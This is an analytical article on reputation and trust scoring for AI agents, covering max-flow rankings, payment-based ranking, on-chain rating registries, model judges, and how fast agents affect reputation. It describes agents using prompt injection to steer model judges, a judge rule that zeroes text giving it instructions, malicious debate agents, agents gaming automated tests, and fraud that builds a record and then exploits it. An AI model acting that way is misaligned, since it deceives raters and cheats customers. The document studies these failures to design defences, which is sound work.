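Suppose Alice trusts Bob up to 5 and Carol up to 3. Bob trusts Dan up to 2, and Carol trusts Dan up to 4. The route through Bob can carry 2 and the route through Carol can carry 3, so Alice's score for Dan is 5. Removing the pipes from Bob to Dan and from Alice to Carol would cut Dan off from Alice, and their capacities also add up to 5. In any network, the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of a set of pipes whose removal cuts off the target from the source.

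Suppose that Bob also trusts Mallory up to 1, and that no other real participant trusts Mallory. Mallory's operator creates a thousand new names and joins them with pipes that can each carry a million. Any flow from Alice to these names must pass through the pipe from Bob to Mallory, so none of them can score above 1.

Loiseau points out that fake names can't raise an agent's maximum-flow score, but that an attacker may still be able to improve its rank. If Alice trusts Mallory up to 3 and Eve up to 1, and Mallory trusts Eve up to 3, then Eve scores 4 and Mallory 3. By withdrawing its trust in Eve, Mallory reduces Eve's score to 1 and ranks above her. PathRank, which ranks parties by the shortest path of trust leading to them, prevents this because an attacker can affect only the paths that run through it, and those lead to parties already ranked below it. Its drawback is that it ignores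 the extra evidence from a party's other supporters.

### Anduin: trust from payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum flow to rank the services that AI agents buy. It bases the ranking on payments rather than ratings. The payments were made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests. The server replies to a request with a price, and the buyer's software resends the request with a signed payment authorisation. The dataset covers 66 million payments on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. The payments totalled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent.

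All four authors did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments. Circle therefore has an interest in showing that payment records are useful.

Anduin links each buyer to every provider it has paid, and the capacity of the link is the amount paid over a recent period, 90 days in the main test. To rate an unfamiliar provider for a particular buyer, it looks for routes of this form:

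buyer → provider the buyer already pays → another customer of that provider → unfamiliar provider.

In the example that Ramji and colleagues give, the buyer has paid a known provider $4. One other customer has paid $8 to the known provider and $8 to the unfamiliar one, and a second customer has paid each of them $1. They compare three ways of scoring the unfamiliar provider:

- Maximum flow gives 4, because both routes share the buyer's own $4 link.
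- The summed rating considers each customer separately. The first customer contributes 4 and the second 1, for a score of 5.
- The amplified rating multiplies the capacity of the buyer's link by the number of customers who have paid both providers. The link can now carry 8, and the score is 8.

The maximum-flow rating cannot exceed what the buyer has spent, which makes it hard to inflate but also produces many ties. In the test, 78% of buyers had ties among the unfamiliar providers. The other two ratings separate providers better because they count the support of several customers more fully.

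An attacker can move money between its own accounts for little more than the transaction fee, which Ramji and colleagues put at 1.7 cents. But a fake customer can support the attacker's provider only after paying one of the buyer's known providers. If the attacker spends *m* dollars at those known providers, its own provider's score can't exceed *m* under any of the three ratings, however many fake customers the attacker creates. This is because every route to the attacker's provider passes through a link between a known provider and a fake customer, and together these links can carry only *m*. They limit the flow just as Bob's link to Mallory did.

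The bound holds only if the attacker owns none of the buyer's known providers. The median payment is one cent, so an attacker might get around this condition by selling something useful. Suppose the buyer has spent $1 on a genuine service that the attacker runs. The attacker creates 1,000 fake customers and has each of them pay $1 to that service and $1 to a second provider, which it also owns. It gets all this money back and pays only about $34 in fees. The second provider then scores 1,000 under the summed and amplified formulas, but 1 under maximum flow, where all flow must pass through the buyer's own $1 link.

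The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has paid the provider that the attacker is promoting, so the bound does not cover a provider that earns real customers and then begins to cheat. And the model treats money spent at honest providers as lost, although the attacker receives services in return. A company that already buys from popular providers could use its ordinary purchases to promote a provider of its own.

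### What it costs to reach the top

Ramji and colleagues computed ratings from the 90 days up to June 21, 2026, and checked which unfamiliar provider each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. They then calculated the cheapest way for an attacker to put a provider at the top of the list for all 813 buyers in the test, or among the top 25. These are the results when link capacities include transaction fees:

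| Ranking method | Buyer's next choice was ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by the known providers' other customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed rating | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified rating | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

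Collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought", here counts how many of the known providers' other customers have also paid the unfamiliar provider. Each fake customer therefore needs only two tiny payments, one to a known provider and one to the unfamiliar one. The amplified rating is about as accurate as collaborative filtering but 23 times as expensive to manipulate. A random guess from the average list of 381 providers would be right about 0.3% of the time.

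Whether $8,259 would deter an attacker depends on what first place is worth. The 813 buyers had spent a total of $41,331 in the 90 days, five times the cost of the attack. But an attacker could target only the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612. Capturing first place on its list costs $291 under the amplified rating, so diverting a few per cent of its spending could cover the cost. Capturing all 813 buyers costs $2,769 more than capturing just the 79 largest, or less than $4 for each additional buyer.

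The test measures how accurately a score predicts which provider a buyer will pay, not whether that provider is good. A customer who paid once, received nothing and never came back still counts in the provider's favor. Just over half of the buyer–provider pairs in the data had only one payment. Counting the days on which a customer paid, instead of the amount, improved the predictions slightly, but it doesn't record complaints either. Anduin could make a scorer such as Cairn harder to flood with fake praise, but it can't replace reports of bad outcomes.

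The 813 buyers are also a small and unusual group. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 made another payment in the following 30 days, and 813 of those tried an established provider they hadn't paid before. Anduin can't rate anything for a buyer without a payment history. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a curated list, but that again requires someone to decide whom to trust. A new provider has no score until someone who shares a known provider with the buyer has paid it. A provider therefore gains little from whitewashing under Anduin, but honest newcomers also have to start at the bottom.

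## Is the feedback collected on AI agents honest and informative?

Ramji and colleagues ranked providers by payments partly because they considered ratings too scarce. They report fewer than 4,000 ratings under ERC-8004, citing *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). But that study counted 155,300 ratings on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. The 4,000 figure probably comes from the number of reviewers, which adds up to 3,767, although it could also come from the 3,058 ratings on Ethereum alone.

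In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains as of August 3, 2026. The two studies don't agree on every blockchain. For BNB Smart Chain, Jin and colleagues report 11,705 ratings in August, but Xiong and colleagues had found 29,444 in May, even though the registry never deletes a rating. The difference may arise because Xiong and colleagues read the ratings directly from the blockchains, while Jin and colleagues took totals from a public registry interface. By either count, AI agents have many ratings, but the counts don't show whether a counterparty can learn anything from them.

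### What ERC-8004 stores

ERC-8004 specifies three registries for each blockchain. One of them, the Identity Registry, gives every agent a number and a transferable token. The token points to a registration file in which the operator describes the agent and lists the addresses of its services.

In the Reputation Registry, any account except the agent's owner and accounts the owner has authorised can post a number about an agent. The number can range from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸. Two free-text tags describe what it measures, and the reviewer can link to a file with details such as proof of payment. Reviewers can revoke a rating, but it stays visible.

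The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the task. Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on the three blockchains they studied.

ERC-8004 has no official score. A counterparty's software chooses which reviewers and tags to include, and the registry returns the average. The standard warns that including every reviewer invites Sybil attacks, and its designers expect other services to compute more sophisticated scores. Those scores still have to start from the same ratings.

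| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
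| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

These figures come from Xiong and colleagues, whose abstract gives slightly different shares for the last row (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%). The abstract describes the listed services as live, but the researchers checked only that a valid file declared a service, so the share of working agents could be lower.

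Most registrations are closer to reserved names than to agents. On Ethereum, 53% of registered agents have no registration file, and 2.6% of registration transactions created 48% of the agents. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents have a valid file, but few files list anything the agent does.

### Why the average means little

Xiong and colleagues conclude that ERC-8004 currently meets none of their four conditions for a trustworthy score. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few reviewers must not be able to move the score at will, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it brings in.

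The scales differ because the standard deliberately lets reviewers record anything from a star rating to a response time in milliseconds. On Base, 764 ratings exceed 100, and 730 of these are agents' revenue figures, typically around 1,600. Averaging nine ratings of 80 with one revenue figure of 1,600 would give 232. Using only ratings with the same tag helps only partly. Among the 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review", the median is 4 but a quarter are 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers rate out of 5 and others out of 100.

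If scores reflected quality, an agent with a high score on one blockchain would tend to score well on another. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the correlation between their two scores was 0.05. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare, and reviewers on the two blockchains tend to rate different things. The ratings may still contain some information, but a counterparty on Base can't use an agent's score from BNB Smart Chain.

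The average also gives a single reviewer unlimited influence. If an agent has *n* ratings with average *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target *t* with one rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*.

The agent with the most ratings in the study had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still add several ratings of 100. Raising an average from *m* to *t* then takes

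*k* = *n* × (*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

of them, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more to reach 90. For the median agent on each blockchain, one is enough, and between 68% and 88% of agents need five or fewer. Most scores are this easy to move because agents have so few ratings, on average between two and seven each. Using the median instead of the average would force an attacker to supply about half of all ratings, but for an agent with two ratings that is hardly an obstacle.

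Few ratings come with evidence that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Reviewers might have paid without saying so, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had. The others may have used a free service or paid in another way, so their ratings aren't necessarily false, but a counterparty can't tell them from reviewers who invented their experience.

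Manipulating ratings costs almost nothing because the attacker pays only the fee for posting one. Xiong and colleagues put this fee at $0.0027 on Base. The median agent that had received payments there through x402 had earned $0.70, or 259 times the fee. Both sums are tiny, and past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain. But the fee doesn't rise with the value of the agent's work, so the same amount could help an agent win a much larger contract.

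### One funder, many reviewers

The only built-in protection against self-praise is that owners can't rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. A new account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked for such accounts by tracing each reviewer back to the account that first sent it this currency. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source, and also linked accounts across the three blockchains.

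Grouping reviewers by their first funder can flag innocent people. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay many customers from one account, so unrelated customers can look like one group unless the researchers filter out such accounts. The same problem arises if an app pays the first fees for all its new users.

The method can also miss attackers because it ignores money that arrives through a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain). Xiong and colleagues examined these cases separately and found an operator on Base who had funded 80 reviewer accounts through one contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions. An attacker could also fund accounts from several exchanges so that they don't share a funding source.

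Some of the flagged groups may be automated rating services rather than frauds. On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, nearly three quarters of all ratings there. Most of these ratings were exactly 70, an odd score for someone promoting their own agents. Removing flagged ratings typically raised the score by 9 points for agents on BNB Smart Chain that still had other ratings. On Ethereum, it typically lowered the score by 11 points, which fits self-promotion better. Whatever the motive, a counterparty who counts 20 accounts with one owner as 20 separate opinions will be far too confident in the result.

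Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each tag, a median or trimmed average of the ratings, proof of an interaction for every rating, and a limit on the influence of accounts with a common funder. They haven't built or tested these changes. Proof of payment alone wouldn't stop fake ratings, because an operator can pay its own agent through a second account for little more than the transaction fee. It would work better combined with the limit on accounts with a common funder, but that limit relies on the same imperfect method of detecting common funders.

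### Popular agents on Moltbook

Even if every account belonged to a different party, ratings could reward the wrong things. Chard and colleagues examined this on Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, which measures each account's standing by its karma. They had a language model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, rate about three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters. The model followed Cairn's written criteria and produced 14,966 ratings.

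The model gave 73% of the agents an average score above 0.65 and about 10% an average score below 0.35. These averages had almost no correlation with karma (*r* = 0.02) or upvotes (*r* = 0.03). Median karma was 117 in the low-scoring group and 116 in the high-scoring group.

Three comments per agent are a small sample, so the averages are noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. But noise can hardly explain the result, because even if it made up half of the variation in the averages, the corrected correlation with karma would still be below 0.03. The sample included only very active commenters, which may have hidden a relationship that exists among Moltbook's other users.

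It is less clear what the model's ratings measure. Low-scoring agents mostly wrote lazy or self-promoting comments with weak reasoning, and the model usually rated them as acting in good faith. The quality of an agent's comments may not indicate whether it delivers what a customer pays for. The study shows that popularity and the model's quality ratings differ, but it didn't test whether either predicts how an agent behaves in a deal.

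To check the first model's ratings, Chard and colleagues had a second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, rate 3,306 of the same comments. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.85. The models agreed almost perfectly on very good and very bad comments and least on middling ones, where they differed by an average of 0.23. This is good evidence that the criteria are clear enough for different models to apply similarly, but weaker evidence that the ratings are correct, because both models might share a bias such as overrating confident writing.

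Cairn's formula partly accounts for this uncertainty by giving these ratings half weight, because the judge only read comments. Three perfect ratings therefore raise a newcomer's score only from 0.5 to 0.57.

### When the judge reads the defendant's text

Language models have some advantages as raters. Many eBay buyers leave no rating, while Cairn can have a small model rate every tool that a coding agent uses, at negligible extra cost. Retaliation also isn't a concern when the model has no dealings with the rated party. The model can also give reasons for each rating, which a counterparty can read.

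Those reasons don't always reach the people who need them. Chard and colleagues tested a search function that finds tools and data sources from a description of a task. The right entry appeared in the top five results 65% of the time overall, but the rate was 34% for entries with mostly negative ratings and 72% for the others. The rates differed because reports of failure resemble task descriptions less closely than reports of success do. A counterparty who searches this way may therefore never see the warning about a bad tool.

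A more serious problem is that the judge has to read text supplied by the agent it is judging. The agent can use that text for prompt injection against the judge, for example by claiming that a human expert has already approved the result. Chard and colleagues warn that short phrases can steer model judges, citing 2024 work by Raina, Liusie and Gales.

Under Cairn's criteria, the judge must give a 0 to any text that tries to give it instructions. On Moltbook the judge caught 18 such attempts. But the defence relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to influence. A successful attack would look like an ordinary good rating, so we can't infer from the 18 cases how many others succeeded.

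Using a second model as a judge helps if the same phrase doesn't fool both models. Checks that don't rely on the agent's account of its work are safer, because the agent's wording can't change the result. For example, a program can test whether a file opens or a payment has arrived. Such checks work best for tasks with a clear result, but much of what people want from AI agents, such as advice or research, has no result that a simple program can test.

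### A hundred copies of one witness

Suppose a hundred agents with different operators rate the same research tool. If they all run on the same language model, they may overlook the same mistake in the tool's output. Nobody is lying or running a Sybil attack, but the hundred ratings contain much less information than a hundred independent ones would.

The loss depends on how strongly the raters' errors are correlated. If all ratings are equally noisy and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, the average of *n* ratings is as accurate as the average of

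*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, ten ratings are worth 1.8 independent ratings and a hundred are worth just under 2. However many copies one adds, the total never exceeds 1/*ρ*, which here is 2. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real correlation will depend on the models and the task.

The Beta model counts each rating as independent evidence despite this correlation. On Cairn, a hundred fresh ratings at full weight give a confidence of 0.97. If they provide only as much evidence as two independent ratings, the formula should give 0.40. The problem could be widespread because most agents rely on a few model families.

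Moltbook's two judges came from different developers, so their agreement is more informative than agreement between two copies of Gemma. They may still make some of the same errors, because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

### MiniRep: limiting the influence of copies

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that doesn't treat copies of one model as independent. The system is for debates in which several AI agents answer the same question, may revise their answers after seeing the others', and then combine them into one. A simple way to combine the answers is to give more weight to agents with better records, but an agent can earn a good record honestly and then exploit it.

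In their example, ten agents have to find the centre of the circle *x*² − 6*x* + *y*² + 2*y* = 9. Seven honest agents correctly answer (3, −1), and three malicious ones answer (3, 1). If each malicious agent's vote has a weight of 0.9 from past work and each honest agent's vote has a weight of 0.3, the wrong answer wins 2.7 to 2.1.

MiniRep therefore also examines the current answers before it combines them:

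- It measures how far each answer agrees with the others, without counting agreement among copies of the same model as independent support.
- A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters estimates whether the answer is correct, and another program looks for signs of manipulation.
- MiniRep adjusts each agent's weight accordingly, limits the total weight of agents that share a model, and combines the answers of a selected group.
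- Afterwards it updates the agents' records for the next question.

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep on solving mathematics problems, programming, and classifying emotions in text. They used seven kinds of attack, including coordinated wrong answers, agents that behave well before attacking, and small changes to a single step of a correct solution. They ran each attack with four mixes of models and four choices of which agents to corrupt, for a total of 112 combinations per dataset.

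MiniRep did best in mathematics, where it reached 66.75% accuracy without attackers and 61.95% with them. The best competing method reached 59.25% and 54.37%. MiniRep beat all the competing methods, which included simple majority voting and a Beta score, in 84 of the 112 combinations, including all 28 with ten agents running on a mix of models. Results without attackers were mixed on the other tasks.

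MiniRep's lead in mathematics was almost the same with attackers (7.6 percentage points) as without them (7.5). This suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing better answers in general rather than from resisting attacks. The checks on current answers may matter more than the agents' records.

The limit on copies works only if the system knows which model each agent runs on. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is realistic where someone manages the registry. But on ERC-8004, operators write their own registration files, so an attacker could claim that ten copies of one model are ten different models. Rewarding agreement can also reduce the weight given to an agent that is right when most others are wrong.

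A debate is also easier to judge than most joint work because every agent answers the same question and MiniRep receives each answer separately. If one agent gathers data, a second analyses it and a third writes the report, the customer may see only the report. A bad rating then applies to all three agents or to the wrong one, unless the operators keep a record of each step that others can inspect.

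### A good record at what?

Even when raters are independent and honest, agents, or the operators who configure them, can learn what earns a good rating and aim for that instead of good work. For example, a programming agent scored by automated tests can write code that works only on the tested cases. The incentive to do this grows as more customers rely on the score.

Skill at one task also may not carry over to another, and a single score hides any difference in skill. An agent that has fixed a thousand small bugs may be poor at finding security flaws, even though customers would describe both jobs as programming.

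A platform could keep separate scores for different kinds of task and show how each result was checked. Passing a quick automated test would then count as weaker evidence than passing an expert review, and the platform could require stricter checks for riskier jobs. Changing some of the tests without notice would make it harder to tailor an agent's work to them.

Separate scores need far more ratings, though. A typical tool on Cairn has about four ratings, so dividing them among four kinds of task would leave about one for each, too few for a recommendation. Related tasks could share some evidence, but then somebody has to decide how much a record of fixing bugs should count toward a score for finding security flaws.

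## What changes when an agent acts thousands of times a minute?

A very fast agent could collect enough ratings within minutes to support many separate scores. It could also harm thousands of customers before the first one complains. How much either matters today depends on how fast AI agents actually trade, which x402 payments partly show.

### How fast do AI agents trade today?

*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for running AI agents' dealings on blockchains, describes transaction rates of "millions per second" as plausible but gives no measurement. The 66 million payments in the data Ramji and colleagues collected took place over 157 days, but would have taken 66 seconds at a rate of one million a second.

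Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, made a larger count, covering 280 days up to June 23, 2026. They identified x402 payments on Base fairly precisely and used a looser rule for the blockchain Solana. Dividing the totals by time and by the number of payers gives these averages:

| | Payments | Per minute, all payers together | Per day, each payer |
|---|---|---|---|
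| Ramji and colleagues, 16 blockchains | 66.1 million | 292 | 2.6 |
| Ling and colleagues, Base | 136.7 million | 339 | 1.0 |
| Ling and colleagues, Solana | 49.5 million | 123 | 0.8 |

*A402* (2026), which proposes a way to tie payments to the delivery of a service, cites over 100 million x402 payments in the protocol's first seven months, or about 330 a minute. An agent making 1,000 payments a minute would make 1.44 million a day, almost three times the average daily total on Base, so sustained trading at that speed can't be common.

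Averages can hide short bursts and a few very active payers. Ramji and colleagues note that an automated agent can make hundreds of small payments within seconds, but don't report how often this happens. Ling and colleagues found that a small share of payers and recipients accounts for nearly all the activity. The Gini coefficient, which ranges from 0 (equal shares) to nearly 1 (one party has almost everything), was above 0.98 for both groups.

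Much of the traffic isn't trade between strangers either. Ling and colleagues traced where payers' money came from and where it went afterwards. In 21% of payments on Base, the payer and recipient were the same account, or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked accounts, which could be a company's internal bookkeeping rather than fraud. The remaining 15%, about 51 payments a minute, may have reached an independent seller.

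The speed of the payments could not show which ones were genuine. Identical trades at machine speed can be a sign of manipulation on a stock exchange, but an honest AI agent may buy the same one-cent service hundreds of times in a row. Ling and colleagues consider perfectly regular timing weak evidence that a script is making payments without real demand, because an honest agent can also run on a schedule. A platform therefore can't discard ratings just because they arrive quickly.

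Payments are an incomplete measure of activity. An agent can send emails, edit files or use a free service without paying anyone, and one payment can cover many requests. Software can easily take a thousand actions a minute, or about 17 a second, so it is worth working out how existing reputation scores would change at that speed.

### Exposure in numbers

Exposure, the harm an agent can do before its score warns the next counterparty, is a product of three quantities:

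exposure = acts per minute × harm per act × feedback delay in minutes.

A freelancer who does one worthless $100 job a day on a platform that withholds ratings for 14 days costs customers $1,400 before the first rating appears. An agent that cheats 1,000 customers a minute out of one cent each causes the same loss in 140 minutes, and $201,600 in losses over 14 days. If it cheats each customer out of $100, losses pass $1,400 in less than a second. Fast agents can be fairly safe when each act matters little, but no realistic feedback system is quick enough to contain one that handles large sums.

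Feedback is delayed until a customer notices the harm and reports it, the platform updates the score, and the next counterparty checks it. Faster computers shorten the middle steps, but a stolen password may go unnoticed for weeks, no matter how quickly the thief acts.

The last step can also take longer than it seems. Chard and colleagues found that when software saves a copy of a Cairn score, the copy does not update until the software fetches the score again. For an agent that acts 1,000 times a minute, an hour-old score is 60,000 actions out of date. Chard and colleagues advise agents to treat each score as an observation made at a particular time and to check it again before acting.

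### Three scores at 1,000 acts a minute

Now suppose every act immediately receives an accurate rating. This is the best case for a reputation system, and it shows how the formula behaves without reporting delays.

An agent can earn 1,000 good ratings in one minute, which gives it a plain Beta score of 0.999. If it then cheats everyone at the same rate, its score after *b* bad acts is 1,001/(1,002 + *b*). The score stays at or above 0.9 for 6.6 seconds, through the 110th bad act. A human seller with ten sales a day would need 100 days to build the same record and could then cheat for 11 days before the score fell below 0.9.

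The human seller and the agent cheat the same number of people before the score falls, so speed alone makes no difference to the formula. But speed matters a lot when complaints are delayed. If customers take an hour to notice the fraud, the human seller makes less than one extra sale in that time, while the agent cheats another 60,000 people.

A second formula multiplies the old counts by 0.99 whenever a rating arrives. It reacts faster, since a perfect score now falls below 0.9 at the tenth bad act. But it also forgives quickly. After a long run of bad ratings, the record holds the equivalent of 100 bad ratings and no good ones. After *n* good acts, the score is

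(101 − 100 × 0.99ⁿ)/102,

which reaches 0.9 at *n* = 238, after about 14 seconds. The human seller would need 24 days of honest work. An agent with a perfect score could cheat 100 customers in six seconds and be back at 0.9 twelve seconds later. A counterparty who checked the score once an hour would probably notice nothing.

Because Cairn's ratings have a three-day half-life, a burst of praise can keep an agent's score high for weeks. If 1,000 good ratings arrive in one minute, they still count as 990 after an hour and 794 after a day. If no other ratings arrive, Cairn's published score stays above 0.9 for more than 16 days, and the confidence value stays above 0.3, the minimum for a recommendation, for almost 29 days.

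Honest complaints offset such a burst slowly. If ten real customers a day then give the agent the lowest rating, its score takes nearly two weeks to fall to 0.5, and by then it has failed more than 130 people.

The following table compares the three kinds of score for an agent that acts 1,000 times a minute:

| | No forgetting | *f* = 0.99 per rating | Three-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad acts that lower the score below 0.9 after 1,000 good ones | 111 (7 seconds) | 10 (under 1 second) | 111 (7 seconds) |
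| Good acts that raise the score to 0.9 after 1,000 bad ones | 9,008 (9 minutes) | 238 (14 seconds) | about 9,000 (9 minutes) |
| Weight of 1,000 good ratings after a day without new ones | 1,000 | 100 | 794 |

At a thousand acts a minute, an agent can complete 4.3 million acts in three days, so a three-day half-life works almost like no forgetting. The half-life still guards against outdated records. If old ratings instead lose weight with each new rating, the score still exposes an agent that turns bad, but only to counterparties who check it often. Keeping every rating makes a bad record hard to bury, but it lets a large good record hide new fraud. None of these methods limits how much a record can grow in one minute.

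### Building a record to use it once

An agent can earn its record in one kind of deal and cheat in another. It could do 1,000 one-cent jobs properly in a minute, then accept a $500 job and keep the money without doing the work. Human sellers are deterred from this by the months of honest work it takes to build a good record, but an agent's speed removes most of that deterrent.

Inventing the record can be cheaper still. Posting 1,000 ratings costs about $2.70 at the median cost that Xiong and colleagues found on Base. Fake payments to support those ratings may cost the attacker even less, because an intermediary called a facilitator normally submits an x402 payment to the blockchain and pays the fee. Ling and colleagues calculate that facilitators could reproduce all 136.7 million payments on Base for about $355,583 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each. The 1.7-cent fee that Ramji and colleagues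 include in their attack costs may therefore overstate what some attackers pay. This matters little for the flow ratings, because most of the cost of attacking them is money spent at honest providers.

Hu and colleagues warn that reputation can produce "false assurance at machine speed". The calculations support this warning for any score that gives 1,000 ratings from one minute the same weight as 1,000 ratings from three years. Under Jøsang and Ismail's weighting by money, 1,000 one-cent jobs would count for only $10, but an agent with real customers for larger jobs could still build a valuable record quickly.

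Probation for newcomers has a similar weakness if a platform measures it in interactions. A probation of 100 small deals lasts ten days for a seller who makes ten sales a day, but six seconds for an agent that makes 1,000 a minute. eBay's sunglasses icon, by contrast, marked new members for 30 days, however much they sold.

Dues paid in money still deter some cheating, since a newcomer who loses a dollar on each deal loses that dollar however fast the deals happen. But Friedman and Resnick assumed that everyone learns about a cheat before the next round. If an agent can cheat for a minute before others find out, at 1,000 rounds a minute, it gains from 1,000 rounds instead of one. In their game, a newcomer whom veterans always cheat earns 2 less per round than a veteran, so dues would have to last roughly 500 rounds to cancel the gain, which few honest newcomers would accept.

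### Why judging more often can weaken discipline

Dellarocas (2006), in *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?*, modeled markets in which a seller's effort is the only uncertainty and some ratings are wrong. He showed that if honest sales are profitable enough, a platform can get more cooperation by updating a seller's public profile only once every *k* transactions, with a summary of the last *k* ratings, than by publishing every rating immediately.

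Suppose an honest seller receives an unfair bad rating 10% of the time, and a careless seller receives a bad rating 50% of the time. If customers avoid a seller after any bad rating, they punish the honest seller after 10% of ratings and the careless one after 50%. If the platform instead publishes ratings in batches of ten, and customers avoid a seller only when a batch contains at least four bad ones, they punish the honest seller after only 1.3% of batches and the careless one after 83%. Batching therefore rewards the effort of being honest much more reliably.

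When ratings update infrequently, a careless seller can serve ten customers before anyone finds out. *Research by Chrysanthos Dellarocas*, from the University of Maryland's business school, explains that more frequent updates give a fraudulent seller fewer chances to cheat but contain more noise. Dellarocas derived formulas for the best interval between updates.

Because he measured the interval in transactions, the agent's speed doesn't affect the trade-off as long as ratings arrive promptly. But a platform that updates scores once a day would let an agent that makes 1,000 deals a minute complete 1.44 million deals between updates. For such agents, a platform should set the update interval by the number of deals or the amount of money at risk.

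In the same kind of market, *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* found that the best achievable efficiency depends on how often honest sellers receive unfair bad ratings, not on how much past history the public profile summarises. A fast agent can therefore collect a million ratings without having a stronger reason to be honest than a slow one, although those ratings may help customers predict its behaviour.

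### Shorter periods and false alarms

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) separates three changes that could all be called "speeding up" a relationship. The partners can care more about the future, change their actions more often, or receive reports on past conduct sooner. If everyone sees exactly what everyone else does, all three have the same effect. Cheating then brings a small gain and an immediate response, and the lost future business matters more because it would have come soon.

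When partners see only noisy results, caring more about the future still helps them cooperate. Acting and reporting more often can make cooperation harder, because each short period contains very little information about what the other partner did.

Suppose that careless work lowers an agent's measured daily quality by two standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical size of random day-to-day variation. A customer who leaves whenever daily quality is more than two standard deviations below normal will wrongly leave an honest agent on 2.3% of days and catch a careless one on 50%.

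If the customer instead judges every minute separately, careless work lowers quality by only 0.05 standard deviations of the minute-to-minute variation, because random variation shrinks more slowly than the average effect as the period gets shorter. The same cutoff of two standard deviations still gives a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, but the customer now makes 1,440 judgements a day and raises about 33 false alarms. A stricter cutoff can bring false alarms back to 2.3% of days, but the chance of catching an agent that is careless all day then falls to just under 3%.

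The measurements are the same in both cases, but the customer loses information by reacting to each minute separately instead of adding the minutes up. A platform can collect ratings continuously and still judge them in larger groups, although it should hide the running total from the agent. Otherwise, an agent that is well ahead by noon can stop making an effort for the rest of the day.

This result depends on the kind of evidence. Some misconduct leaves rare but clear evidence, such as a missing payment. If honest agents lose a payment once in 10,000 deals and dishonest ones once in 100, a missing payment is 100 times more likely from a dishonest agent, whether the customer checks every minute or every month. Frequent checks therefore do no harm here, and publishing the result quickly limits other customers' exposure to the dishonest agent. A platform could publish proven theft immediately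 and hold mild complaints about quality until it has a batch.

### Reputation in continuous time

*Reputation Effects and Equilibrium Degeneracy in Continuous-Time Games* (Faingold and Sannikov, 2007) studies the extreme case, in which a firm can change its behaviour at any moment while customers watch a continuous stream of noisy results. In one example, a service provider chooses how much to invest in quality, from 0 to 1, and customers choose how much of the service to use, from 0 to 3. Each unit costs them 1. They can't observe the investment, and heavy use lowers quality for everyone.

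A unit of the service is worth *a*(4 − *b*) to a customer on average, where *a* is the provider's investment and *b* is average use. If the provider could commit to full investment, customers would increase their use until 4 − *b* = 1, so *b* = 3. The provider would earn 3, spend 1 on quality and keep 2.

If customers know for certain that the provider only pursues profit, it invests nothing, customers don't use it, and it earns nothing. More patience or more informative results can't change this. Threatening to leave after bad results doesn't work, because customers would leave honest providers by mistake so often that the benefit of cooperation would disappear. Promising more business after good results would help, but a provider that is already doing as well as it can has nothing more to gain.

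Discipline returns if customers think the provider might be the type that always invests fully, regardless of profit. A profit-seeking provider can then gain by imitating that type. The more patient it is, the closer its earnings come to 2.

The provider never imitates the committed type perfectly, because it makes an effort only while customers are unsure which type it is. Once they are almost certain that it is committed, they explain away bad results, so the provider can stop making an effort without losing them. Effort is also pointless when customers are almost certain that it isn't committed, because good results don't persuade them. This suggests that an agent with an extremely high score may need closer checking than one with a middling score.

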